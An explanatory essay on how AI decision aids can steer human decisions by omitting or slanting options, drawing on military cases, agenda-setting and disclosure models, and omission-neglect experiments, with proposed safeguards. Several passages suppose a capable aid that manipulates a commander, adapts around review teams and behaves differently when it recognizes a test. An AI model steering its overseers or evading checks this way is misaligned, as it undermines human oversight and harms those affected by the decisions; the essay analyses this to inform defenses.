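# Safeguards against AI steering decisions through the options it presents

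## How a list of options can steer a decision, and the defenses proposed

People who make large decisions seldom draw up the options themselves. A commander gets a few courses of action from the staff, and a doctor may get a short list of treatments from a piece of software. A decision aid is the person, staff or system that prepares a choice for someone else. The decider makes the choice and answers for it, and the option set is the list the decider sees. This list usually leaves out some feasible options, so whoever trims it has some influence over the outcome without the authority to decide it. Political scientists proved formally that control of the list is a form of power long before AI systems wrote such lists. Now the aid is often an AI system that can produce a ranked list in seconds, for a decider who may have no time to write an alternative.

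A decision aid can steer by omission, which means leaving out a feasible option, or by presentation, which covers the order, wording and emphasis of the remaining options and any default or recommendation that comes with them. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a paper from the US National Defense University, warns that an AI system constrains independent judgment by narrowing the options, which is omission, and by ranking and framing them, which is presentation.

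### An evacuation with five ways out

Take an invented case. A commander must get 400 people out of a town by nightfall. Five courses of action (the military term for worked-out options) are feasible:

- A: drive out by the north road
- B: drive out by the south road
- C: an airlift
- D: leave by sea
- E: negotiate a truce and walk out under it

The aid lists A, B and C, and recommends A.

Suppose this commander would pick the sea route, D, if she saw all five options in equal detail and had time to think. Suppose also that she would pick the south road, B, from the three on the list if their presentation didn't influence her. Omitting D moves her choice to B, because she can't choose an option that isn't listed and that she doesn't think of herself. The presentation then moves her from B to A, the north road, which is listed first, has the longest paragraph and is recommended. She still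 makes the decision herself, but 400 people leave by a road that was her third choice at best.

This can happen even if everything in the briefing is true, including the distances and the risk on the south road. But overselling is easier for her to check than omission. If she suspects that the aid has oversold A, she can ask for the same detail on B and C, which are already in front of her. To suspect that D is missing, she has to think of boats herself, and experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing such gaps.

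### Three kinds of aid

How much this should worry anyone depends on why the aid left out D and E.

A flawed aid's errors serve no goal. D fails a feasibility check because the aid's harbor data predate a pier repair, and E never comes up because the planning templates contain only vehicle and aircraft movements. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a similar, realistic example. A system whose training rewarded decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly, because the training data contain few such tactics.

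A self-interested aid gains from a particular choice. The gain may be financial, as when the firm that supplies the software also supplies the trucks, but it need not be. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an aid whose training accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, so that it puts easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of important ones. They also describe a model that an adversary has tampered with, in which case the adversary gains from the choice.

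A capable aid has a stake and can also predict the decider and adapt to the safeguards around it. If it has learned that this commander reads the first option closely, skims the rest and distrusts truces, and that a second team will check the list for missing options, it can put D back with a gloomy paragraph about the sea state. It then gets the same result by presentation that it used to get by omission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways count two ingredients of such an aid among the failures that researchers have already seen in experiments with frontier models: sycophancy, which is telling operators what they want to hear, and hidden behavior that stays dormant during testing until something triggers it. Neither is the same as planning around a particular commander and her staff, so the capable aid is partly a forecast.

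### Automation bias and the triage trap

If the commander takes A simply because the software recommended it, that is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to miss what it does not mention. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes two flight-simulator studies, one for each tendency. In a small NASA study in 1992, the automated checklist called for shutting down engine 1, while the ordinary gauges showed worse damage to engine 2. Three quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down engine 1, compared with one quarter of those with a paper checklist. In the other study, by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people flying with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97% of the same problems. Psychologists call this second kind of lapse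 an error of omission, a term for the person's failure to look rather than the aid's failure to list an option, which is the problem in the evacuation.

Talbert (2026) bases his argument in *The Triage Trap* on that difference. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes a failure in AI-assisted targeting that he says automation bias doesn't cover. Under automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system prefers. In the triage trap, the system filters out the competing targets beforehand and shows a single "best" one, so the commander only approves a target instead of choosing one. In the evacuation, automation bias explains the move from B to A, while the triage trap explains why D was missing from the commander's options.

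Talbert insists on the distinction because the remedies differ. Calibration and skepticism help a commander who overrates a recommendation, but a skeptic looking at one highlighted building has nothing to compare it with. Rules about delegation don't help either, because they cover who may decide and are based on the assumption that this person can see the options. Talbert concludes that doctrine must specify where a system has to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows decisions.

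Talbert's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that proposes targets, whose operators reportedly spent little time on each one, though he grants that the reports are politically contested. He also cites Patriot missile crews who trusted an automated classification over contrary human observations in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft. By his own account, the crews failed to weigh cues they could see, so the case illustrates the pressure to trust a system rather than the trap of not seeing what it leaves out. The closest fit is an anecdote from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras. A role-player, lightly disguised and with his head lowered, left by a side exit, and the system lowered the priority of that camera's feed without notice. An analyst found him by manually rewinding the footage, but only because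 a different sensor had suggested that he was gone. Talbert reasonably presents this as an illustration rather than proof.

Besides the change in doctrine he proposes three guardrails:

- Separate finding from engaging, so that the person who locates a target with the AI's help is not the one who authorizes the strike.
- Hide the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment.
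- Require the decider to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and pause the authorization if no plain sentence comes.

He adds that challenging a target should be as easy as accepting it, because people will approve it if questioning it takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

All three measures apply only once a target is already on the screen, so a commander could follow every one of them without learning that D existed. Talbert says they protect the forming of a choice and not merely the selection, but he partly concedes this gap when he writes that, without a duty on the system to show alternatives, no amount of later friction can fully prevent the trap. He also acknowledges other drawbacks. Separate roles need people whom small units don't have, and some of the guardrails would do harm in missile defense, where seconds count. Crews under pressure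 will find workarounds, and "ritualized compliance" can weaken the judgment that the measures exist to protect. The one-sentence rationale seems most prone to this, since it could become a stock phrase by the fortieth target of the night.

### The case for letting AI write the list

French and Lindsay share many of these fears. They don't want AI to make military decisions, citing automation bias and arguing that officers who stop making hard ethical choices lose the skill, and that responsibility blurs when a machine has in effect decided. But they hold that the "most ethical and valuable role" for AI in command is generating options, which is the use Talbert warns about.

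French and Lindsay reason that someone under the stress of fire gets tunnel vision, or falls into a false dilemma and sees two choices where there are five. They cite Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. According to an analysis they cite, the marines, who had just lost one of their own to a bomb, missed visual cues such as a car that rode too high to be carrying explosives. A system that scanned the scene and reported "not carrying a heavy load", without suggesting what to do about it, might have helped them see other choices. Where there is time, the system could set out the pros and cons of several courses of action. French and Lindsay insist that it never offer only one, because a single option would make the system a voice of authority and bring back all the earlier dangers.

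They and Talbert agree on that condition, but they judge the machine's list against different baselines. It looks like a gain to French and Lindsay, who compare it with what an exhausted officer would come up with alone, and like a loss to Talbert, who compares it with everything that was feasible. Both can be right about the same list. If our commander had only the two roads in mind, the aid has widened her choice by adding the airlift, but it has still left out the boats. It is harder to know whether she would have thought of the boats without being given a list, and neither text has evidence on that.

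The evacuation also shows how little the condition asks. The aid offered three options. It complied.

### Military use in 2026

The US military already uses an AI system that lets users compare options for a strike. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US government, combines intelligence reports, drone video and satellite images, and labels possible targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can select a target that the AI has detected, view nearby strike assets and compare options by constraints such as time to strike. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy head ordered that Maven become an official program with stable funding, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays Reuters. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that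 summer, Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and defense officials say it was used to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

Other systems are closer to the evacuation example. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about how to govern such agents. COA-GPT, an Army system that generates and compares whole courses of action, was part of a large exercise in California in July and remains an experimental testbed, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape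 Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports Air Force figures from a 2025 experiment in which two vendors' systems produced and ranked over 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody reads 300 courses of action, so ranking an option 280th has much the same effect as leaving it out. In a run that autumn, the best machine-made options scored 97% on a test of tactical viability, against 48% for options that officers took about 19 minutes to write, according to *Armata SUA trece la nivelul următor* (Moise, 2026). The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because it sets the best of the software against the officers as a whole, on problems deliberately chosen from outside the officers' normal training. The Air Force also said that no tool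 was ready for operational use. A high viability score doesn't show that a list is complete, since every option on it can be viable while other good options are missing.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action.

### The defenses

Some standard advice concerns the people who use and oversee the aid. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set criteria for when to use such a system, train and qualify its operators, certify units regularly and keep records of incidents. Other defenses change the list or what the decider does before and after reading it. For each defense, it matters whether it still works when the commander has ten minutes to decide and whether a capable aid could get around it.

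- Independent generation works against omission: the commander or a separate team writes down courses of action without seeing the aid's list, so that a missing sea route shows up in the comparison.
- Displaying rejected options is also a measure against omission, since the aid has to show what it considered and dropped, with the reason.
- Randomized order lets chance decide which option stands first, and rotation gives each option each position equally often across many lists; both address presentation, and only the part of it that comes from position.
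- Eliciting criteria first means that the commander states what matters (speed, say, or risk to civilians) before she sees any options, so that a persuasive write-up of A cannot change the standard, which makes it chiefly a defense against presentation.
- A devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the favored option whatever he or she believes, is there to weaken the pull of the recommendation, which is again presentation.
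- A red team attacks the plan or argues from the adversary's side, and its sponsors hope for help on both channels: faults in A that the briefing played down, and courses that nobody listed.
- Structured analytic techniques are written procedures, such as scoring each piece of evidence against several hypotheses, that should keep analysts from settling too early, whether because one answer came with better packaging (presentation) or because nobody wrote down the others (omission).
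- In AI debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, mainly so that a slanted case for A meets a rebuttal (presentation), though an opponent might also name the option that the first system left out.
- Competing generators are several people or systems that each produce a list of their own, in the hope that one of them supplies what another omits.

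## What formal models say about control over the options

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much someone gains from being the only person who can write the proposal. In the school budget votes they had in mind, a superintendent proposes a figure and residents vote on it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback amount that the law sets in advance. Political scientists call the person who writes the proposal the agenda setter and call this account the setter model.

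### One proposal, take it or leave it

The model also works with a single decider. Suppose the commander in the evacuation has to decide how many trucks to send. She thinks 40 is right and judges any other number by its distance from 40. If she rejects the proposal, only the 10 trucks already in town will go. That is 30 away from her ideal, so any number from 10 to 70 is at least as good to her as rejecting the proposal. The aid comes from the firm that rents out the trucks, and it is built to get 65 sent. It proposes 65, and she accepts because that is only 25 away from her ideal.

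The aid hasn't lied or used any persuasive wording. It only has to be the sole source of proposals and to know her ideal and her fallback. If her ideal is m and the fallback is a lower number q, the most it can get is 2m − q. (Romer and Rosenthal assume only that satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls. The figure of 70 also requires that she dislikes too many trucks exactly as much as too few.)

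Now suppose a staff officer who hasn't seen the aid's proposal suggests 45. The commander accepts it because it is only 5 away from her ideal. If the aid had predicted this, the best it could have done is propose 45 itself. The table gives the ceiling for several cases.

| Trucks if she refuses | Independent suggestion | Most the aid can get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 70 |
| 25 | none | 55 |
| 0 | none | 80 |
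| 10 | 75 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |

The independent suggestion can be poor and still limit the aid, as long as it is better for the decision-maker than doing nothing. If she wants 40 trucks, a suggestion of 60 still lowers the aid's ceiling by 10. A suggestion of 75 wouldn't lower it, because 75 is no better for her than doing nothing.

Reordering the list has no effect in this model. The commander compares each number with her ideal, so she picks 45 over 65 whichever comes first. Randomizing the order is therefore useless, while generating options independently helps a lot. The result about randomization follows from the model's assumption that presentation doesn't matter.

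The first three rows are less obvious. The worse the fallback, the more the aid can extract. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and spend as much as possible. If a new bridge is worth building, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give it the same size whatever the state of the old one. But voters with a crumbling bridge will approve a more expensive replacement than voters with a decent one. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have required federal programs to justify all their funding from scratch. If the alternative to an agency's proposal is no agency, legislators may approve more spending than they otherwise would.

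A deadline has the same effect on the commander. As nightfall approaches, doing nothing becomes a worse option, so she will accept proposals she would have refused at noon. Time pressure therefore gives the aid more influence over the decision, even if her judgment stays perfect.

### When a group decides

A committee is easier to steer than one person, because the order of the votes can change the result even if nobody's preferences change. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tried this on their own flying club, which was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had narrowed the choice to a few hundred possible fleets, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about them. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda (the sequence of questions used to narrow the options), and the club chose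 the fleet they had wanted.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Three equal factions rank three fleets:

- The first prefers small to mixed to large.
- The second prefers mixed to large to small.
- The third prefers large to small to mixed.

Two of the three factions prefer a small fleet to a mixed one, two prefer mixed to large, and two prefer large to small. Whichever fleet is left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever writes the agenda can pick the winner, provided everyone votes sincerely. No member changes their mind, so this isn't an order effect in the psychological sense. It doesn't work on a single commander with consistent preferences.

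Plott and Levine claimed only that controlling the agenda can control the decision "within a range of circumstances", and said they didn't know the limits of that range. Because one meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, they also ran several series of experiments, which Levine and Plott (1975) reported alongside the club vote in an earlier working paper.

A large body of theory held that members can considerably reduce the setter's power by looking ahead and voting strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objects that this theory covers only one special type of agenda, and that the setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, once all the types that parliaments commonly use are allowed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stronger result for a setter that can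 make one proposal after another, fitting each to whatever the last vote left in place. Even with sophisticated voters and no way to make binding promises about later proposals, the setter in a broad class of cases gets its favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. So a committee that keeps sending the aid back for another proposal may be helping it. A single decider is safer, since she can refuse any offer she likes less than what she already has.

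### What silence gives away

The commander in the setter model knows everything about the proposal in front of her. Disclosure games deal with a decider who lacks information that another party can show or withhold but cannot falsify. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why withholding may fail.

Suppose the aid holds a survey that grades the north road from 1 to 4, with 4 the safest. The commander will send more trucks if the grade is higher, so an aid with a 4 shows it. She can then infer that a hidden survey is at most a 3. An aid with a 3 therefore shows it too, to avoid being taken for something worse, and an aid with a 2 does the same. Only an aid with a 1 has no reason to show the survey, so she treats a hidden survey as a 1. Economists call this unraveling.

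Vague statements fail for the same reason. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) analyzes a version in which a seller may certify that quality lies within a range. The buyer always acts as if the quality were at the bottom of the range, so the seller always picks a range with the true quality at the bottom. This result requires only one interested party and one skeptic, not a rival or a second team.

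The argument holds only if the decider knows which way the aid leans and the aid's silence has no innocent explanation. An aid that profits from trucks has reason to make the boats look bad, so a commander who knows this should assume the best about the boats when it is vague about the sea route. But if the aid left out the harbor data because a file failed to load, she would be wrong to infer that it was hiding something.

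Worse, she has to know what the aid could have shown her. Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, describe a buyer who knows that a product's quality is 2 or 3 but has never heard of an extra feature it may have. The feature is harmful at quality 2 and useful at quality 3. Each unit costs $4.

Take a product of quality 2 with the feature. A buyer who knew this would buy one unit, for a payoff of 14. The unaware buyer assumes that the product is the ordinary kind, buys two units and gets 8. By keeping quiet about the feature the seller takes in $8 instead of $4. At quality 3 the incentive runs the other way, since the informed buyer wants four units and the unaware one only three, so the seller gladly brings the feature up. The buyer therefore hears about the feature only when it is good news, and has no reason to find this suspicious. (In the laboratory Li and Schipper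 found a difference in the predicted direction, but it was only marginally significant.)

A commander who has never thought of boats is in the same position as this buyer. These models imply a simple remedy, which is a standing form with headings for road, air, sea and negotiation. If no one has proposed an option by sea, she sees a blank under that heading and can be suspicious of it. Her staff can write the form months earlier, so it takes almost no extra time when a decision is urgent. The form doesn't help with options that fit none of its headings.

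### Bringing in a rival

Unraveling can also fail because the informed party commits to a reporting rule before it learns the facts. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow modeled this in 2011. Suppose the north road is safe on 30% of days, and the commander will use it only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The aid reports "clear" on every safe day and on three sevenths of the unsafe ones, and she knows this rule. "Clear" then comes up on 60% of days and is right half the time. She is correct to follow it, but she uses the road twice as often as it is safe. The model seems to fit software well, since developers usually decide how a system reports before the day's data arrive. In a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) argues that full commitment is closer to the real institution in most applications.

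Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would lead to the outcome the median voter wants, or whether some of the monopoly power would survive.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that whether a decider needs competition between the parties informing her depends on how sophisticated she is. A sophisticated decider who knows the parties' interests may not need it, because she can assume the worst about anything they withhold, which pushes them to disclose it (unraveling). A naive decider, who takes what she is shown at face value, does need competition. It works if the parties' interests are opposed enough that, whenever she is about to choose something other than what she would choose with full information, some party prefers the full-information choice and can show her the evidence.

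In the evacuation, a second aid from another trucking company meets none of these conditions. Both firms gain from using the roads, so neither aid will mention boats. An aid from a shipping company will, if it knows about the repaired pier. But neither the trucking company nor the shipping company profits from a truce, so if E, the negotiated walk-out, is the best course, both may be content to leave it out even though they compete. Three rival aids can omit as much as one if none of them has a reason to propose the missing options. Whether real AI systems differ enough to propose different options is an empirical question.

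In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica modeled several senders who each choose what information to produce. They found that competition can increase or reduce what the decider learns. Competition is certain to leave her at least as well informed as collusion would, whatever the senders want, only if each sender could alone supply any more informative picture that all of them could produce together. This condition is demanding, and a shipping company that can inspect the pier but can't see the road surveys doesn't meet it.

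Outside information can also backfire without any rival. *When Public Signals Backfire*, an economics working paper, models somewhat naive receivers who see a public signal related to what the sender knows. If the signal is favorable, they think better of a silent sender, which gives the sender more reason to stay silent. The receivers can end up knowing less than they would without the signal. A favorable weather report could have this effect on our commander by making a missing road survey seem harmless.

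Schipper and Woo (2019), as summarized by Heifetz and colleagues, model election campaigns in which voters may be unaware of whole issues until a candidate raises them. How much voters learn depends on political competition, how narrowly candidates target their messages, negative campaigning, and how well voters reason about a candidate's motives. For an AI aid, targeting is the most worrying of these, because a rival cannot respond to a private briefing it hasn't seen.

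### Models of choice through an AI

Two papers from 2026 model the adviser as an AI system. In *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), the system receives a menu of options, may misread it, and recommends the option it ranks highest on the menu as it understood it. It can therefore ignore options that were on the menu or recommend one that wasn't. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, and the AI reads "economics" too broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal.

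Kops and Tsakas assume that the misreading is at least consistent, meaning that if one menu contains another, the AI's reading of the larger one contains its reading of the smaller one. Suppose the aid recommends A, the north road, from all five courses, and is then given a menu with only D, the sea route. If it answers D, its reading of that menu includes D, so its reading of the five did too, and it therefore ranks A above D. If it answers with something else, it may have misread the sea route. One extra query can thus help to distinguish an aid that ranks an option below another from one that fails to register it, and these problems need different repairs.

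An aid can agree with the decider every time she checks and still have different preferences, because several preference orderings can usually explain the same recommendations. Kops and Tsakas prove that the ordering becomes fully identifiable under a stricter condition, in which one menu never appears to contain another in the AI's readings unless it really does. Even then, the AI may recommend something outside the menu. The theory also treats the AI as a fixed rule, but a capable aid that recognized the one-item menu as a test could answer D and keep burying D in the real briefings. The test also covers only options that someone has already thought of.

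Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, ask how many options an AI should recommend. In their model, it takes the user effort to describe what she wants and to search the recommendations. The list has to cover whatever she leaves unsaid. Covering every combination of three unstated preferences with three levels each would take 27 options. If the AI samples from its best guess about her, the best policy may combine a partial description with several options. If the AI can optimally adjust how much weight it gives her description, and products have many features, the best policy relies almost entirely on either the description or the search, whichever takes less effort.

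This suggests that, for a commander with ten minutes, precisely stated criteria can partly replace a long list, and that a short list isn't in itself a sign of steering. But the AI in the model shares the user's goal. A self-interested aid could leave out the sea route and also say it was saving her time.

### How closely real deciders resemble these

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) writes that the model he helped create imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. He notes that to predict an outcome with it, an analyst must first specify what the setter wants, what the voters want, the rules, how far ahead voters look and who knows what. An analyst studying an AI aid seldom knows what the setter wants.

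Researchers can test parts of the setter model. Romer and Rosenthal proposed to use Oregon's school districts, where the legal fallback if voters rejected a budget depended on the local tax base in 1916, raised by 6% a year. A small base in 1916 should have no effect on current school spending if voters get the budget they want, but the setter model predicts that it would raise spending, because rejecting the budget would leave those schools with little or nothing. McCarty and Poole fitted a generalized version of the model to bargaining between American presidents and Congress. They found strong evidence for the basic structure of agenda control but rejected several of the specific predictions.

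That record supports using the models to find the direction of a safeguard's effect, but not its size. They show that omitting options can steer even a decider with no biases, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real commander would think of the boats unprompted. Except for the search cost in Dong and colleagues' model, they also assume that reading the options takes no time or effort, so the commander weighs the fifth course of action as carefully as the first, however little time is left before dark.

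## Experiments on missing options and slanted lists

An oversold north road is easier to catch than a missing sea route, because the commander can inspect a slanted description or hand it to a staff officer for a second opinion, while an omission leaves nothing to check.

Slant can still have a large effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups of people how deadly various illnesses and accidents are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die of it. Another estimated how many survive for each one who dies, and the other two worked from a given total of patients or deaths. The researchers converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000. For diabetes, the averages ranged from 52 to 5,666 depending only on the form of the question. The true figure was 800. But anyone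 who suspects the wording can catch an effect this large by asking the question two ways and comparing the answers.

Animals and people have trouble learning from the absence of a feature, even in very simple tasks. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons on two displays that differed by a single mark. The birds easily learned to tell the displays apart when the mark meant food, but mostly failed when its absence meant food. *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (Newman, Wolff and Hearst, 1980) found a similar gap in adults, who struggled to work out what made some patterns "good" when the answer was a missing feature.

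Consumer psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for the same weakness in everyday judgments. People rate a product or plan on the facts they are given and think little about the facts left out. *Reference Dependence in Bayesian Reasoning*, a paper on probability problems, describes it in people without training, who often picture a problem using only the information in front of them.

### The car that wouldn't start

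In the best-known test of this, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. For every 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, the students estimated how many delays each branch accounted for.

One group saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw a tree with three of the six named branches missing. Leaving a fault off the diagram doesn't make it less common, so if the students had allowed for what was missing, "all other problems" would have grown by the full share of the missing branches. The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

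| Who judged the pruned tree | Branches missing | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row moved only about 16% of the missing share into "other". They spread the rest over the branches they could still see, so the battery's share went from 26% to 43%. In the second row, students moved about 28% of the missing share into "other".

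Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share and the students moved 16%, although the difference is shaky because only 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree and 13 saw the full one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) later supported the milder reading, reporting that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still didn't fully adjust. Expertise helps but leaves a large part of the error in place, even among mechanics, who could probably list the missing branches if asked.

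A second experiment, with students, repeated the result and also found that those who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. A briefing that lists only three of the six dangers on the north road may therefore make the whole road look safer, as well as hiding the other three.

*Fault Trees* also tested changes in presentation. Adding detail to the branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made that kind of problem seem more important. A reader could in principle spot either change in the diagram. But nothing in the pruned trees showed that branches had been removed, and people rated them as nearly as complete as the full tree.

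The fault tree is an imperfect stand-in for a list of options because its branches are causes, which have to add up to 100%, while courses of action don't. The experiment measures only how much people think is missing, so evidence on whether they would have chosen differently has to come from other experiments.

### Why people don't feel the gap

People may leave "other" too small for several reasons, which call for different remedies. They may not think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and put it in a branch they can see (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations against each other by varying how believable the cover story was and separately observing which causes people came up with.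 Their evidence pointed to availability.

If that is right, telling the commander to distrust the aid will do less than one might hope, because doubting what the aid says won't make her think of boats.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* complicates this. When the task was to generate reasons for the failure, people who knew relatively little about the subject gave a larger share to "all other problems" if they came up with fewer reasons, even though thinking of more causes gives someone more evidence that they exist. Generating many reasons felt hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many left to find. Those who knew more about the subject relied on the reasons they had recalled, not on how hard the search had felt.

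### When people know that someone is holding back

Nobody in the fault-tree experiments had an obvious motive to leave anything out. Economists have tested cases in which one party clearly gains by withholding information. According to the disclosure models, unraveling should force that party to reveal everything.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with paid participants at computer terminals. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

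Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender withheld a number, and both their guesses and their stated beliefs were too generous. They knew that senders could withhold numbers and wanted high guesses, but they didn't fully infer that a withheld number was unfavorable.

The senders' results are more worrying for AI aids. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and the senders' predictions were accurate on average. Senders who expected more trust withheld more. Ordinary participants, without a model of the individual receiver, could therefore predict how far receivers would be too trusting well enough to profit from it. A capable aid would need at least this much foresight to do the same, which is evidently not hard to achieve.

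The receivers also knew that a silent sender was hiding a number from 1 to 5, whereas a commander who has never thought of the sea route would not know that it was missing.

### Half the facts, and more confidence

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked whether people given half the relevant information feel less informed. They recruited 1,501 Americans online and kept the 1,261 who passed an attention check. All of them read about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay where it was.

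A control group of 252 read seven points: three in favor of merging, three in favor of staying separate and one neutral. Two other groups read the neutral point and only one side's arguments, the second group those for merging and the third those for staying separate. After making a recommendation, half of each one-sided group answered questions about how well informed they felt. The other half read a second article with the arguments they had missed, and could then change their minds.

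Which arguments people read greatly affected their recommendations. In the control group, 55% wanted to merge the schools, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the case against it.

Little in the one-sided groups' other answers suggested that they noticed anything was missing. Gehlbach and colleagues measured how adequate people thought their information was, using questions about its quantity, relevance, importance and trustworthiness, and found no difference between the one-sided groups and the control group. People in all groups rated their own competence to decide at about 81 out of 100. Those with half the facts were more confident in their recommendation than the control group, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65. On average, all three groups expected a clear majority of other people to agree with them.

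Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their result may seem trivial, because people can't notice that something is missing if nobody has told them it exists. They also admit that articles with arguments on only one side might look like a stacked deck. But this one-sidedness also supports their result. Seeing three arguments for merging and none against is a clue that someone selected them, and few readers seem to have used it.

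A set of arguments was missing here, but both options stayed in view throughout. In the evacuation, a similar briefing would mention the sea route but give only its drawbacks. Omitting the route altogether would give the reader even less information.

### Which prompts and warnings helped

The fault-tree experiment already included the weakest kind of warning. The instructions told everyone that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that the diagram therefore had a line for other problems. The students in the first pruned group read this and still moved only 16% of the missing share to that line. No group went without the notice, so it may have helped somewhat. But most of the error remained, which suggests that a standard line at the bottom of an AI system's output saying that other options may exist may also leave most of the error in place.

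Supplying the missing information worked much better. When Gehlbach and colleagues gave people the second article, roughly a third of them reversed their recommendation, and the two groups' overall support for merging became comparable to the control group's. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67. The researchers had expected first impressions to stick. They suspect that people would be harder to move on a subject where they already held strong opinions, as in older research on the death penalty. A commander who has spent the morning defending the north road might also be harder to move.

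This result favors independent generation of options and displaying rejected options, because both show the decider the missing material. It depends on someone else having that material and the decider receiving it before the decision is final.

Asking people to look for gaps themselves had mixed results. The finding on ease of recall suggests keeping the request small. An inexperienced officer asked to name two other ways out of a town may suspect that there are more. If she is asked for ten, she may get stuck at four and conclude that no others exist. This is only an inference, because the experiment measured people's estimates about faults, not how many good options they found. If it holds, the smaller request would suit a hurried commander because it is both quicker and more effective.

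The timing of the question may also matter. In a pilot for *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, researchers described a restaurant to 104 people one attribute at a time, starting with the most important. After each attribute, they asked whether people were ready to judge the restaurant or wanted to know more. After five attributes, 60% still wanted more, and 84% were ready before the thirteenth. This suggests that people can notice that a description is incomplete when asked partway through. But the other 40% were satisfied with five attributes, and the pilot had no comparison group of people who weren't asked.

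Feedback helped in the disclosure experiment, where Jin and colleagues report excessive trust in silence specifically among people who lacked repeated feedback. But feedback can correct this only if receivers later find out what the sender was hiding, which is easy to arrange when the hidden information is a secret number.

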